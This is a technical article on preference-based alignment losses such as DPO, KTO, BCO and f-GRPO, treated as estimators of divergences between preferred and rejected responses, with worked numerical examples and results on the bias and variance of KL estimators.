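# Preference-based alignment losses as divergence estimators: what the statistics predict and what experiments show

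## Preference training and measures of difference between distributions

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. People, or another model in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the model toward the kind of response they preferred. Developers use it to make chatbots more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests. The best-known loss function, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023. Identity preference optimization (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) and binary classifier optimization (BCO) followed within a year or so.

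Statisticians have long studied how to estimate the difference between two probability distributions from samples. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that minimizing the loss in popular alignment methods also yields an estimate of the difference between the distributions of good and bad responses. Estimators of this kind have known faults. Some are very inaccurate on small samples, some fluctuate wildly, and some need more data than anyone could collect. If preference losses share these faults, that might explain problems practitioners encounter, such as models that get worse with further training.

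### From comparisons to a loss

A preference dataset consists of prompts x, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). The usual model of how raters choose is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It assigns each response a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

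The probability that raters prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Suppose a dangerous request has just two possible responses, a refusal and a compliant answer, and raters prefer the refusal 80% of the time. The refusal's reward is then higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, and adding the same constant to both rewards does not change that percentage.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses the comparisons in two steps. It first fits a reward model to them. It then trains the language model, or policy π, to earn high reward without moving far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model π_ref. The second step maximizes the KL-penalized objective

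E_(y∼π)[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own responses, and β > 0 sets the price of drift. The best policy has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. Some algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π = π*.

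If the reference model in the example refuses half the time, the ideal policy at β = 1 refuses four times for every time it complies. At β = 0.1, the odds of refusal become 4¹⁰ to one, about a million to one, so a small β turns a moderate preference into near-certainty. The ideal policy also depends on the reference model. If the reference model complied nine times in ten, the ideal policy at β = 1 would still comply 69% of the time, even though most raters prefer refusal.

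Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model by running this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which needs only the two models' probabilities. Writing m for the reward margin, r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l), and maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices gives the DPO loss:

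L_DPO = −E[log σ(m)].

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight β·σ(−m). The weight is close to β for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly by a large margin, and close to zero for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a large margin, because the loss flattens out there, which is called saturation.

The DPO loss never stops falling as the margin grows, and that causes trouble when raters agree. If every comparison in the data favors the refusal, only an infinite reward gap fits, and DPO pushes the probability of compliance toward zero whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples produce this situation even when the true preference is far from unanimous. With a true rate of 80%, three comparisons all favor the refusal about half the time. Their alternative, IPO, replaces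 the logistic loss with a squared error around a finite target:

L_IPO = E[(m/β − 1/(2β))²].

(The original formula uses τ instead of β and has a constant factor in front, which doesn't move the minimum.) With β = 0.1 and an 80% preference, DPO arrives at a million to one and IPO at about 20 to one.

KTO and BCO do without pairs. Both need only single responses with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Their loss is

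L_KTO = E[λ_y − v(x,y)],

where v = λ_D·σ(r̂ − βz₀) for a desirable response and v = λ_U·σ(βz₀ − r̂) for an undesirable one. The weights λ are 1 by default, λ_y is whichever of them applies, and the reference point z₀ is an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref). Each example contributes a loss between zero and λ_y, so KTO saturates in both directions: a response that the policy scores hopelessly wrong has as little pull on the gradient as one it scores perfectly. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in this when labels are noisy and a risk of underfitting when the hard examples matter.

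BCO trains an ordinary binary classifier whose output is the implicit reward. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the loss

L_BCO = −E₊[log σ(r̂ − δ)] − E₋[w(x)·log σ(δ − r̂)],

with the averages running over thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. The shift δ is the midpoint between the two groups' average implicit rewards. The weight w(x) corrects for the two kinds of feedback coming from different prompts, as they would if a model wrote good essays and bad code. On paired data, where w(x) = 1, this loss always exceeds the DPO loss. For a pair with shifted rewards a and b, the classifier's loss is log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b)], which multiplies out to the log of 1 + e^(b−a) plus two positive terms, and log(1 + e^(b−a)) is the DPO loss. Pushing the classifier loss down therefore caps the DPO loss too.

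### Four f-divergences

KL belongs to a larger family. For distributions P and Q and a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

D_f(P ‖ Q) = E_Q[f(P/Q)],

the average, over outcomes drawn from Q, of f applied to the density ratio P/Q. If the distributions are identical the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. Different choices of f penalize large and small ratios differently.

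Let P be the ideal policy from the example at β = 1, which refuses with probability 0.8 and complies with probability 0.2, and let Q be the reference model, which does each with probability 0.5. The density ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. For the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u − 1)², so the divergence is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36. The KL divergence is 0.5 × 1.6 ln 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.193. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here 0.3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from their even mixture, which refuses with probability 0.65. The table repeats each calculation for a second Q, a reference model that refuses 999 times in 1,000.

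| Divergence | f(u) | Q = (0.5, 0.5) | Q = (0.999, 0.001) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | 0.300 | 0.199 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)] | 0.051 | 0.072 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| KL | u ln u | 0.193 | 0.882 | none |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.360 | 39.6 | none |

The second Q is closer to P than the first by total variation, but over a hundred times farther away by chi-squared. Compliance has probability 0.2 under P and 0.001 under the second Q, a density ratio of 200, and chi-squared squares this ratio. KL grows only with the ratio's logarithm, but it is also unbounded, and both become infinite if P can produce something that Q never does. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon are bounded however extreme the ratios get.

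Density ratios of 200 are modest for language models. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so small changes compound. If a policy makes each token in a 200-token response 5% more likely than the reference model does, the density ratio for that response is about 17,000.

Two differences in notation can mislead anyone comparing papers. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) and *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) both list a Jensen–Shannon function without the leading ½, which doubles every value and raises the maximum to 2 ln 2. Papers also differ on which direction of KL they call "reverse KL", and the direction changes the value. In the first case above, KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.193, while KL(Q ‖ P) is 0.223.

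### Estimating a divergence from samples

These calculations used known probabilities. In practice, only samples are available, and any number computed from them is an estimate that would differ on another dataset. The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average over many such datasets and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the individual estimates scatter around that average.

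Two fair coins show how an estimate of total variation can be biased. If we flip each coin ten times, we can estimate the total variation from the observed frequencies. The true value is zero, but the frequencies seldom match exactly and the estimate cannot be negative, so it averages about 0.18. Flipping each coin a thousand times instead reduces the average tenfold, to 0.018.

KTO deliberately accepts bias in its estimate of the reference point z₀ in exchange for lower variance. A faithful estimate would require fresh responses from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log density ratios, and replace a negative result with zero. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, and that replacing negative results with zero adds upward bias while reducing the variance.

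Sample complexity is the number of samples an estimator needs to come within a given error of the truth with a given probability. The term also applies to fitted models. For example, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) concerns the sample complexity of learning a reward model from comparisons. A lower bound on sample complexity limits every estimator in a given class, including any not yet invented.

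### Preferred and rejected, policy and reference, policy and ideal

Papers on preference training often mention divergences, but not always between the same two distributions. Three pairs of distributions are common, and they are easy to confuse because DPO has some connection to each. The two-response example shows how they differ. Every preference pair in its dataset contains one refusal and one compliant answer, and refusals make up 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. Training starts at the reference model and, if it succeeds, ends at the ideal policy.

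| KL divergence | Start, β = 1 | End, β = 1 | Start, β = 0.5 | End, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred from rejected responses | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Policy from reference model | 0 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Policy from ideal policy | 0.223 | 0 | 0.754 | 0 |

The divergence in the estimation result is between the preferred and rejected distributions, P⁺ and P⁻. It is a property of the dataset, so training on a fixed dataset improves only the estimate of it. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar and colleagues show that the lowest value a general family of losses can reach is −D_f(P⁺ ‖ P⁻). The result rests on variational lower bounds, which are expressions in a free function that never exceed a divergence and equal it for the best choice of function. A good estimate of this divergence carries little information about how far the model has moved. In the example, the DPO loss reaches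 the same minimum of 0.50 for both values of β, but the final drift from the reference model is more than twice as large for one value as for the other.

That drift, the divergence between the policy and the reference model, starts at zero and usually grows. RLHF penalizes it with weight β, and KTO estimates it as z₀. *Beyond Reverse KL* introduced f-DPO, which replaces the KL penalty with other f-divergences. This changes the ideal policy, and the implicit reward applies the derivative f′ to the density ratio where DPO applies the logarithm. Overoptimization is a fall in true quality as training increases drift. The term comes from RLHF, where a policy can keep gaining reward from an imperfect reward model while its responses get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality also rises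 and then falls in DPO and related methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit.

The divergence between policy and ideal policy should shrink as training succeeds. RLHF minimizes it without mentioning it, since the KL-penalized objective equals −β·KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant. Han and colleagues made it the explicit target of their method, f-PO, and allowed any f-divergence in place of KL. Strictly, f-PO compares rescaled versions of the two policies, which coincide exactly when the policies themselves do. With a reward model and several responses per prompt, it converts the rewards and the implicit rewards into two sets of probabilities over those responses and minimizes the divergence between them. With only labeled pairs, it assigns the preferred response a probability of 1 − ε and the rejected one ε, which gives the loss

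(1 − ε)·f(σ(m)/(1 − ε)) + ε·f(σ(−m)/ε).

Setting f(u) = −log u and letting ε shrink to zero recovers −log σ(m), the DPO loss. Han and colleagues call this the reverse KL case, which in the notation used here corresponds to KL(π* ‖ π), the opposite direction from RLHF. Both directions are zero at the same policy, so the choice makes no difference if the model can reach π*. If it can't, KL(π* ‖ π) penalizes the model for missing responses that the ideal policy would give, while KL(π ‖ π*) penalizes it for giving responses that the ideal policy would avoid.

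According to *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025), f-PO is guaranteed to have π* as its optimum only in the version that uses a trained reward model and an estimate of Z(x), the two things DPO was designed to avoid. The pairwise shortcut loses this guarantee. The paper's own method instead fits the ratios between the probabilities of different responses. At the optimum of the DPO loss, the odds of one response against another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. These ratios determine π* completely, without Z(x).

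## Deriving preference losses as lower bounds on divergences

The definition of an f-divergence contains the density ratio P/Q, which can't be computed directly from sampled responses. Statisticians therefore rewrite the divergence as a maximum over functions, which requires estimating only averages. The KTO, BCO and DPO losses all have this form, though DPO has it in a different way from the other two.

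### The variational bound

A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangent lines. For a convex function f, the tangent with slope t is the line tu − f*(t), where

f*(t) = the largest value of tu − f(u) over all u

is called the convex conjugate of f. So for every u and t,

f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t),

with equality when t = f′(u), the slope of the curve at u.

Now let u be the density ratio P/Q at some outcome, and let t be the value T that a function of our choosing, the critic, assigns to that outcome. Averaging the left side over Q gives the divergence. On the right, the average of (P/Q)·T under Q is simply the average of T under P. Therefore

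D_f(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)].

The right side no longer contains the density ratio, so anyone with samples from P and Q can estimate both averages for any critic they choose. Every critic gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the bound is exact when T = f′(P/Q). The proof in *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also covers outcomes that P can produce and Q cannot.

In the two-response dataset, refusals make up 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, and the KL divergence is 0.832. For KL, f*(t) = e^(t−1) and the best critic is T = 1 + ln(P/Q), which is 2.39 for a refusal and −0.39 for compliance. T averages 1.832 over the preferred responses and e^(T−1) averages 1 over the rejected ones, so the difference is 0.832, which equals the KL divergence. A cruder critic that assigns 1.5 to refusals and 0 to compliance gives a lower bound of 0.576.

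### From the bound to KTO, BCO and KLDO

Preference training builds the critic from the implicit reward r̂. Take P to be the preferred distribution P⁺ and Q the rejected distribution P⁻, set T = g(r̂), and reverse the sign so that a better bound means a lower loss:

L_FDO = −E₊[g(r̂)] + E₋[f*(g(r̂))].

Haldar and colleagues introduced this general loss in 2025 as the f-divergence optimizer (FDO). The link g is an increasing function that maps any real number to a value the critic may take. Some divergences need a link because f* is infinite for certain inputs. For example, a total variation critic cannot exceed ½. The loss cannot fall below −D_f(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) for any policy.

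The f in this loss is unrelated to the f in f-DPO, which measures the policy's drift from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues) extends f-DPO to nonconvex functions, which the bound above does not cover.

**KTO and total variation.** With both weights λ set to 1, KTO charges 1 − s for a preferred response and s for a rejected one, where s = σ(r̂ − βz₀). Adding the averages for the two groups gives

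L_KTO = 1 − (E₊[s] − E₋[s]).

Since s lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions cannot differ by more than the distributions' total variation distance. The loss is therefore at least 1 − TV(P⁺, P⁻), the value Haldar and colleagues give at the optimum. Reaching this bound would require infinite implicit rewards, because s would have to be 1 for every response more common among the preferred ones and 0 for every response more common among the rejected ones.

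The 2026 paper lists ½σ(r̂) as the link for total variation. With this link, the critic takes values only between 0 and ½, so the estimate can be at most half the total variation. Using σ(r̂) − ½ instead would remove this limit.

**BCO and Jensen–Shannon.** Without the shift δ and the weight w(x), BCO is ordinary binary classification of responses as preferred or rejected. With equal numbers of each, the best classifier assigns a response the probability P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻) of being preferred, which corresponds to r̂ = ln(P⁺/P⁻). (Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, estimate this density ratio directly.) Substituting it into the loss gives

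−E₊[log(P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻))] − E₋[log(P⁻/(P⁺ + P⁻))] = ln 4 − 2·JS(P⁺, P⁻).

In the example, the lowest loss is 1.001 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.193. The FDO recipe uses the link g(r̂) = ln 2 + log σ(r̂), for which f*(g(r̂)) = −ln 2 − log σ(−r̂), and gives BCO's loss minus ln 4.

**KLDO and KL.** The KL-divergence optimizer, KLDO, is a new loss from the 2025 paper. It uses a tighter version of the KL bound. Adding a constant c to the critic changes the original bound to

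E_P[T] + c − e^(c−1)·E_Q[e^T],

and the best choice is c = 1 − ln E_Q[e^T]. Substituting it gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T],

which is never worse than the original for the same critic. The crude critic from the example now yields 0.672 instead of 0.576. Setting T = r̂ and reversing the sign gives

L_KLDO = −E₊[r̂] + ln E₋[e^r̂].

Because the logarithm is outside the average, the gradient of the second term is a ratio of two averages, and computing that ratio on small batches gives a biased result. Haldar and colleagues replace the denominator with a moving average over recent batches. The exponential also causes high variance, because a few rejected responses with large implicit rewards can dominate the average.

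### The policy as a constrained critic

The equalities above assume that the implicit reward can take any value for any response. But the reward is computed from a policy whose probabilities sum to one, so for each prompt the average of e^(r̂/β) under the reference model must be 1.

The example shows that this constraint can matter. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model refuses half the time. BCO's best critic assigns ln 4 to a refusal and −ln 4 to compliance, so e^r̂ would be 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125, and no policy has those implicit rewards. Without the shift δ, the best available policy refuses 89% of the time and gives an estimate of 0.162 for a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.193. With the shift restored, the estimate equals the divergence, and the best policy refuses 94% of the time. KLDO reaches its optimum without a shift because adding a constant to the critic does not change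 the KLDO loss.

KTO does much worse here, reaching an estimate of at most about 0.30, half the true total variation of 0.6. When z₀ is exact, the implicit reward averages exactly βz₀ over the policy's own responses, so a policy that nearly always refuses has s close to ½ for refusals, whereas the best critic would have s = 1.

A single constant works in this example because there is only one prompt. With many prompts, each may need a different constant, which neither BCO nor KLDO provides. However, the constraint is usually much looser for real language models than for a model with two possible responses. The rated responses are a tiny fraction of everything a real model could write, so training can adjust their probabilities almost freely while the probability of unrated responses changes to compensate. The equality may then hold on the training sample, but with unpredictable changes to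 the unrated responses.

The inequality needs none of these allowances and holds for any policy.

### DPO as a bound for ordered pairs

DPO doesn't fit the FDO form because its loss depends on the difference between two implicit rewards and can't be split into one average over preferred responses and another over rejected ones. In the slides for their 2025 paper, Haldar and colleagues match KTO and BCO to familiar divergences, but match DPO only to a "DPO-induced divergence". Their theorem relates DPO to total variation (TV) only in one direction and up to constants. They state that the lowest DPO loss is Ω(−TV), meaning at least of the order of minus the total variation. Since the DPO loss is never negative, this bound doesn't narrow down its value.

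A sharper statement, derived here from the definitions above, is possible for distributions over pairs. It is not a theorem from one of these papers.

Let S be the distribution of the triple (x, y_w, y_l), a prompt with its preferred response first and its rejected response second. Let S′ be the same distribution with the two responses swapped. Now consider a classifier that receives a prompt and two responses and must determine whether they came from S or S′, that is, whether the better response is first. If its score is the reward margin m, its loss is

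−E_S[log σ(m)] − E_S′[log σ(−m)].

Swapping two responses changes the sign of their margin, so the second term equals the first, and each is the DPO loss. The classifier's loss is therefore exactly 2·L_DPO. By the BCO calculation, no classifier can have a loss below ln 4 − 2·JS(S, S′). Dividing by two and rearranging gives

ln 2 − L_DPO ≤ JS(S, S′).

The bound holds for any policy and any preference data, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero, the loss is ln 2 (about 0.693), and the bound is zero.

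Suppose one prompt has two responses, A and B, and raters prefer A 90% of the time. S gives probability 0.9 to the order (A, B) and 0.1 to (B, A), and S′ reverses those probabilities. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.368. The table shows DPO's estimate of this divergence at increasing margins of A over B.

| Margin of A over B | DPO loss | Lower bound, ln 2 − loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
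| 1 | 0.413 | 0.280 |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.507 | 0.186 |
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.307 |

When raters prefer A to B in 90% of comparisons, the bound is exact at a margin of ln 9, the log odds of A winning. Beyond that margin the policy is overconfident, and the 10% of comparisons that favor B raise the loss by more than the other 90% lower it. At a margin of 10 the bound is negative, which is valid but uninformative because a divergence is never below zero. The bound approaches its maximum, ln 2, only if raters never disagree and the margin grows without limit.

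With more than two responses, the bound is exact if every margin equals the log odds of the corresponding comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal policy π* has these margins. Z(x) cancels from them, so requiring the policy's probabilities to sum to one does not loosen the bound. For the bound to be exact, the policy class only has to contain π*.

If people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO can estimate the divergence as zero even when it is positive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and the three pairings are equally common. The true divergence is again 0.368. But DPO's three margins around the cycle must add up to zero, and its loss is lowest when all three are zero. The loss therefore stays at 0.693 and the estimate at zero, however much data DPO has.

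DPO and BCO can also estimate very different quantities from the same comparisons. Suppose raters score responses on a common scale without error, and each pair consists of two responses drawn at random from the same source. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) gives the density of the response at each rank. For pairs, the preferred density is 2F times the source density and the rejected density is 2(1 − F) times it, where F is the share of responses that score lower. These two distributions overlap heavily, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2 − ½, or 0.193. The ordered pairs do not overlap with their swapped versions at all, so their divergence is the maximum, ln 2, or 0.693. In general, the divergence between ordered pairs is at least as large as that between single responses, because discarding one response from each pair cannot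 add information.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, presents DPO as a Donsker–Varadhan bound on the mutual information between the policy and a model of preferred responses. Mutual information is the KL divergence between two variables' joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions. To reach the DPO loss, the derivation replaces averages inside a logarithm with one preferred and one rejected sample. This raises the expression on average, so it need not remain a lower bound. The submission attributes DPO's trouble with very improbable responses to the Donsker–Varadhan form and proposes a Jensen–Shannon loss as a remedy. But DPO already has an exact Jensen–Shannon form, so the known faults of Donsker–Varadhan estimators do not necessarily apply to it.

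### Alignment consistency

Divergence estimation would be of little use for training if the policy behind the best estimate were a bad one. Haldar and colleagues therefore also study which policy minimizes each loss. They call a method alignment consistent if its optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·h(R(x,y)) / Z(x),

where R is the density ratio P⁺/P⁻ and h is a non-decreasing function that isn't constant. In other words, training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that is larger for responses more typical of the preferred group.

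The factor h(R) follows from the best critic, which satisfies g(r̂) = f′(R). Solving for the implicit reward gives r̂ = g⁻¹(f′(R)), so h(R) = exp(g⁻¹(f′(R))/β). The table applies the formulas in *f-GRPO & Beyond* to the two-response dataset, where R is 4 for a refusal and ¼ for compliance. The last column assumes β = 1 and a reference model that refuses half the time. Reverse KL, which is KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺), and squared Hellinger, with f(u) = (√u − 1)², are new here.

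| Divergence | Existing loss | Factor h(R) | Odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | KTO | Step at R = 1 | Certain refusal |
| Jensen–Shannon | BCO | R^(1/β) | 16 to 1 |
| KL | KLDO | Proportional to R^(1/β) | 16 to 1 |
| Reverse KL | None | R^(1/β) | 16 to 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | None | R^(1/(2β)) | 4 to 1 |
| Chi-squared | None | exp(2(R − 1)/β) | 1,808 to 1 |

With the same data and β, different divergences can produce very different final policies. With total variation, a response that is slightly more common among the preferred responses than the rejected ones gets the same boost as one that never appears among the rejected ones. The chi-squared factor grows exponentially with R, so one response with a very high ratio can receive nearly all the probability.

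These formulas assume an unconstrained critic, so they are only approximate where the sum-to-one constraint binds. In this example, BCO without its shift ends at odds of about 8 to 1, half those in the table. The constraint can even reverse the order of two responses with similar density ratios if the reference model produces one of them much more often than it appears in the data.

According to a summary of their 2025 paper, Haldar and colleagues do not rigorously prove alignment consistency for DPO. The property follows under the Bradley–Terry model if both responses in each pair come independently from the same source. A response with a higher reward then wins a larger share of its comparisons, so it has a higher density ratio, and DPO's optimal policy multiplies its reference probability by a larger factor.

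A larger factor does not guarantee a higher probability, because the reference model may favor the worse response. In their paper on ranked preferences, Haldar and colleagues show that the trained policy then prefers the better response only when β is at most the gap in the two responses' implicit rewards divided by the log of the reference model's odds in favor of the worse one. For example, suppose refusal is the better response but the reference model complies nine times in ten. With the Jensen–Shannon factor, the gap is ln 16 and the log odds are ln 9, so refusal becomes the likelier response only if β is below about 1.26. They also extend FDO to rankings of several responses, with pairs as the simplest case.

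Training on a fixed dataset changes only the estimate of the divergence, not the divergence itself. This matters for one of the main claims in Haldar and colleagues' 2025 paper, that divergence estimation explains why safe and harmful prompts form separate clusters in a model's internal representations after safety training. A divergence between two sets of responses implies nothing by itself about representations of prompts. The paper connects the two through a classification theorem, which shows that an alignment-consistent policy makes a prompt's safety label recoverable with probability above one half. The probability is at least as high with compliance–refusal data, in which the preferred response is a refusal for a harmful prompt and a helpful answer for a safe one. The theorem concerns what can be inferred about a prompt from the policy's behavior. Separate clusters are a natural way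 for a network to implement such behavior, but the divergence bound does not require them.

### From labeled responses to rewards

Many models now learn from numerical rewards instead of preference labels. For example, a program might check whether the answer to a math problem is correct and return 1 or 0. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this setting, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest.

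*f-GRPO & Beyond* adapts the FDO loss to this setting, where samples come from the current policy, π_old, rather than from preferred and rejected datasets. Importance sampling can convert averages over the preferred and rejected distributions, p⁺ and p⁻, into weighted averages over these samples, with weights p⁺/π_old and p⁻/π_old. Since p⁺ and p⁻ don't exist yet, Haldar and colleagues construct them from the rewards, using e^r for responses above the average reward and e^(−r) for those below it. Within a group, the weight of an above-average response is therefore proportional to exp(r − log π_old), and that of a below-average response to exp(−r − log π_old).

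With these weights, the FDO loss has a term −weight·g(r̂) for each above-average response and a term +weight·f*(g(r̂)) for each below-average response. The final f-GRPO loss also multiplies each term by the size of the response's advantage and by 1 + 1/β, so that responses far from the average have more influence and the gradients are similar in size to GRPO's.

Dividing by π_old could make the weights very uneven. If two responses have the same reward but the log-probability of one is lower by 10, a modest gap for texts of several hundred tokens, the less probable one gets about 22,000 times the weight. In a group of eight or sixteen responses, a single response on each side may then have almost all the weight.

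The two constructed distributions never overlap, since one contains only above-average responses and the other only below-average ones, so their divergence is always the maximum possible for the chosen f. The paper gives this maximum as the limit of f(u)/u for large u, but the full value for non-overlapping distributions also includes f(0), which makes it 1 rather than ½ for total variation. Because this value is known in advance, estimating it provides no information about the model or the task, and f-GRPO uses the divergence only to design the update.

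f-GRPO's update differs from GRPO's. Suppose the reference model answers a math problem correctly 30% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Starting from that model, one exact round of GRPO at β = 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 8.9, which raises its probability to 79%. One exact round of f-GRPO removes every below-average response, which raises the probability to 100%. With finer-grained rewards, each round discards the responses below the current average and so raises the average, until only responses with the highest reward remain. Haldar and colleagues prove this for infinitely large groups and exact minimization in every round, but actual training uses small groups and a limited number of gradient steps.

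The paper also defines a hybrid loss, f-HAL, as a weighted average of the FDO loss on labeled preferences and the f-GRPO loss on rewards. f-HAL estimates a divergence between two mixtures, each combining labeled responses with responses selected by reward. These mixtures can overlap, so their divergence does depend on the data. The proof that f-HAL increases the average reward assumes that as the reward rises, preferred responses don't become less common and rejected responses don't become more common. A learned reward model that gives high scores to bad responses would violate that assumption.

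## What is proved about estimating divergences from samples

When the averages in a variational bound come from a limited number of samples, the error can grow very quickly with the divergence. Most of the relevant theorems come from research on mutual information, which is a KL divergence. KL values below are in nats, which use natural logarithms.

### Two estimators of KL

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, turned the first KL bound of the previous section into an estimator. Given samples from P and Q, it searches a class of positive functions g for the one that maximizes

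mean_P[ln g] − mean_Q[g] + 1,

where each mean runs over the samples. With unlimited data the best g is the density ratio P/Q. This is the earlier bound with the critic T = 1 + ln g, and later papers call it NWJ. The Donsker–Varadhan (DV) estimator instead maximizes

mean_P[T] − ln mean_Q[e^T].

In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network as the critic T on small random batches. Their method, MINE, made the DV estimator popular in machine learning.

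For a given critic, DV's estimate from a small batch is too high on average, a problem NWJ avoids. DV subtracts the log of a batch mean, which is on average lower than the log of the true mean because the logarithm is concave. In the two-response dataset, refusals make up 80% of P and 20% of Q, and the KL divergence is 0.832. Suppose the critic is the best one, ln(P/Q), and each batch contains two samples from Q. The mean of e^T is 0.25 for two compliant answers (64% of batches), 2.125 for one of each (32%) and 4 for two refusals (4%). The logs of these means average −0.59 instead of zero, so the estimate averages 1.42. With 64 samples from Q it averages 0.85. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that the sampled DV value is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

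The gradient is also biased, as with KLDO, because it contains the ratio

E_Q[e^T·∇T] / E_Q[e^T],

an average of ∇T in which each sample has weight e^T. A batch supplies both the numerator and the denominator, so a sample with a large e^T raises both and partly cancels its own weight. In a batch of one, the weight cancels completely. In the example, refusals drawn from Q should carry 80% of the weight, which exactly balances their 80% share of P and leaves the best critic unchanged. In batches of two they carry only 34% on average, so training keeps raising the score of refusals even though it is already correct. In batches of 64 they carry about 79%.

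The moving average that KLDO uses to reduce this bias comes from MINE. It leaves a single sample with little effect on the denominator, and according to Belghazi and colleagues a small enough learning rate makes the bias as small as desired. Poole and colleagues found a firmer justification. Adding the constant 1 − ln a to the critic in the NWJ bound gives, for any positive a,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^T]/a − ln a + 1.

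If a is the moving average, the gradient of this expression is exactly MINE's corrected gradient. Reporting its value instead of the DV value gives a number that is, on average, a valid lower bound.

*Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions* (2025), a physics paper that uses MINE, notes that even with the correction, some bias remains in the gradient's direction, the critic's scores can drift, and exploding exponentials can distort the estimate. Adding a constant to every score leaves the DV bound unchanged, so the bound does not prevent this drift.

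### Variance that grows exponentially

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, considered what happens when training has already succeeded and the critic gives the true density ratio, r = P/Q. Both estimators must still average r over samples from Q. The true average is 1, but individual values may be very far from it:

Var_Q[r] = E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ e^(E_P[ln r]) − 1 = e^KL − 1.

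The second equality holds because multiplying by r converts an average over Q into an average over P. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. A mean of n independent samples has 1/n of the variance of one sample, so the variance of the mean is at least (e^KL − 1)/n.

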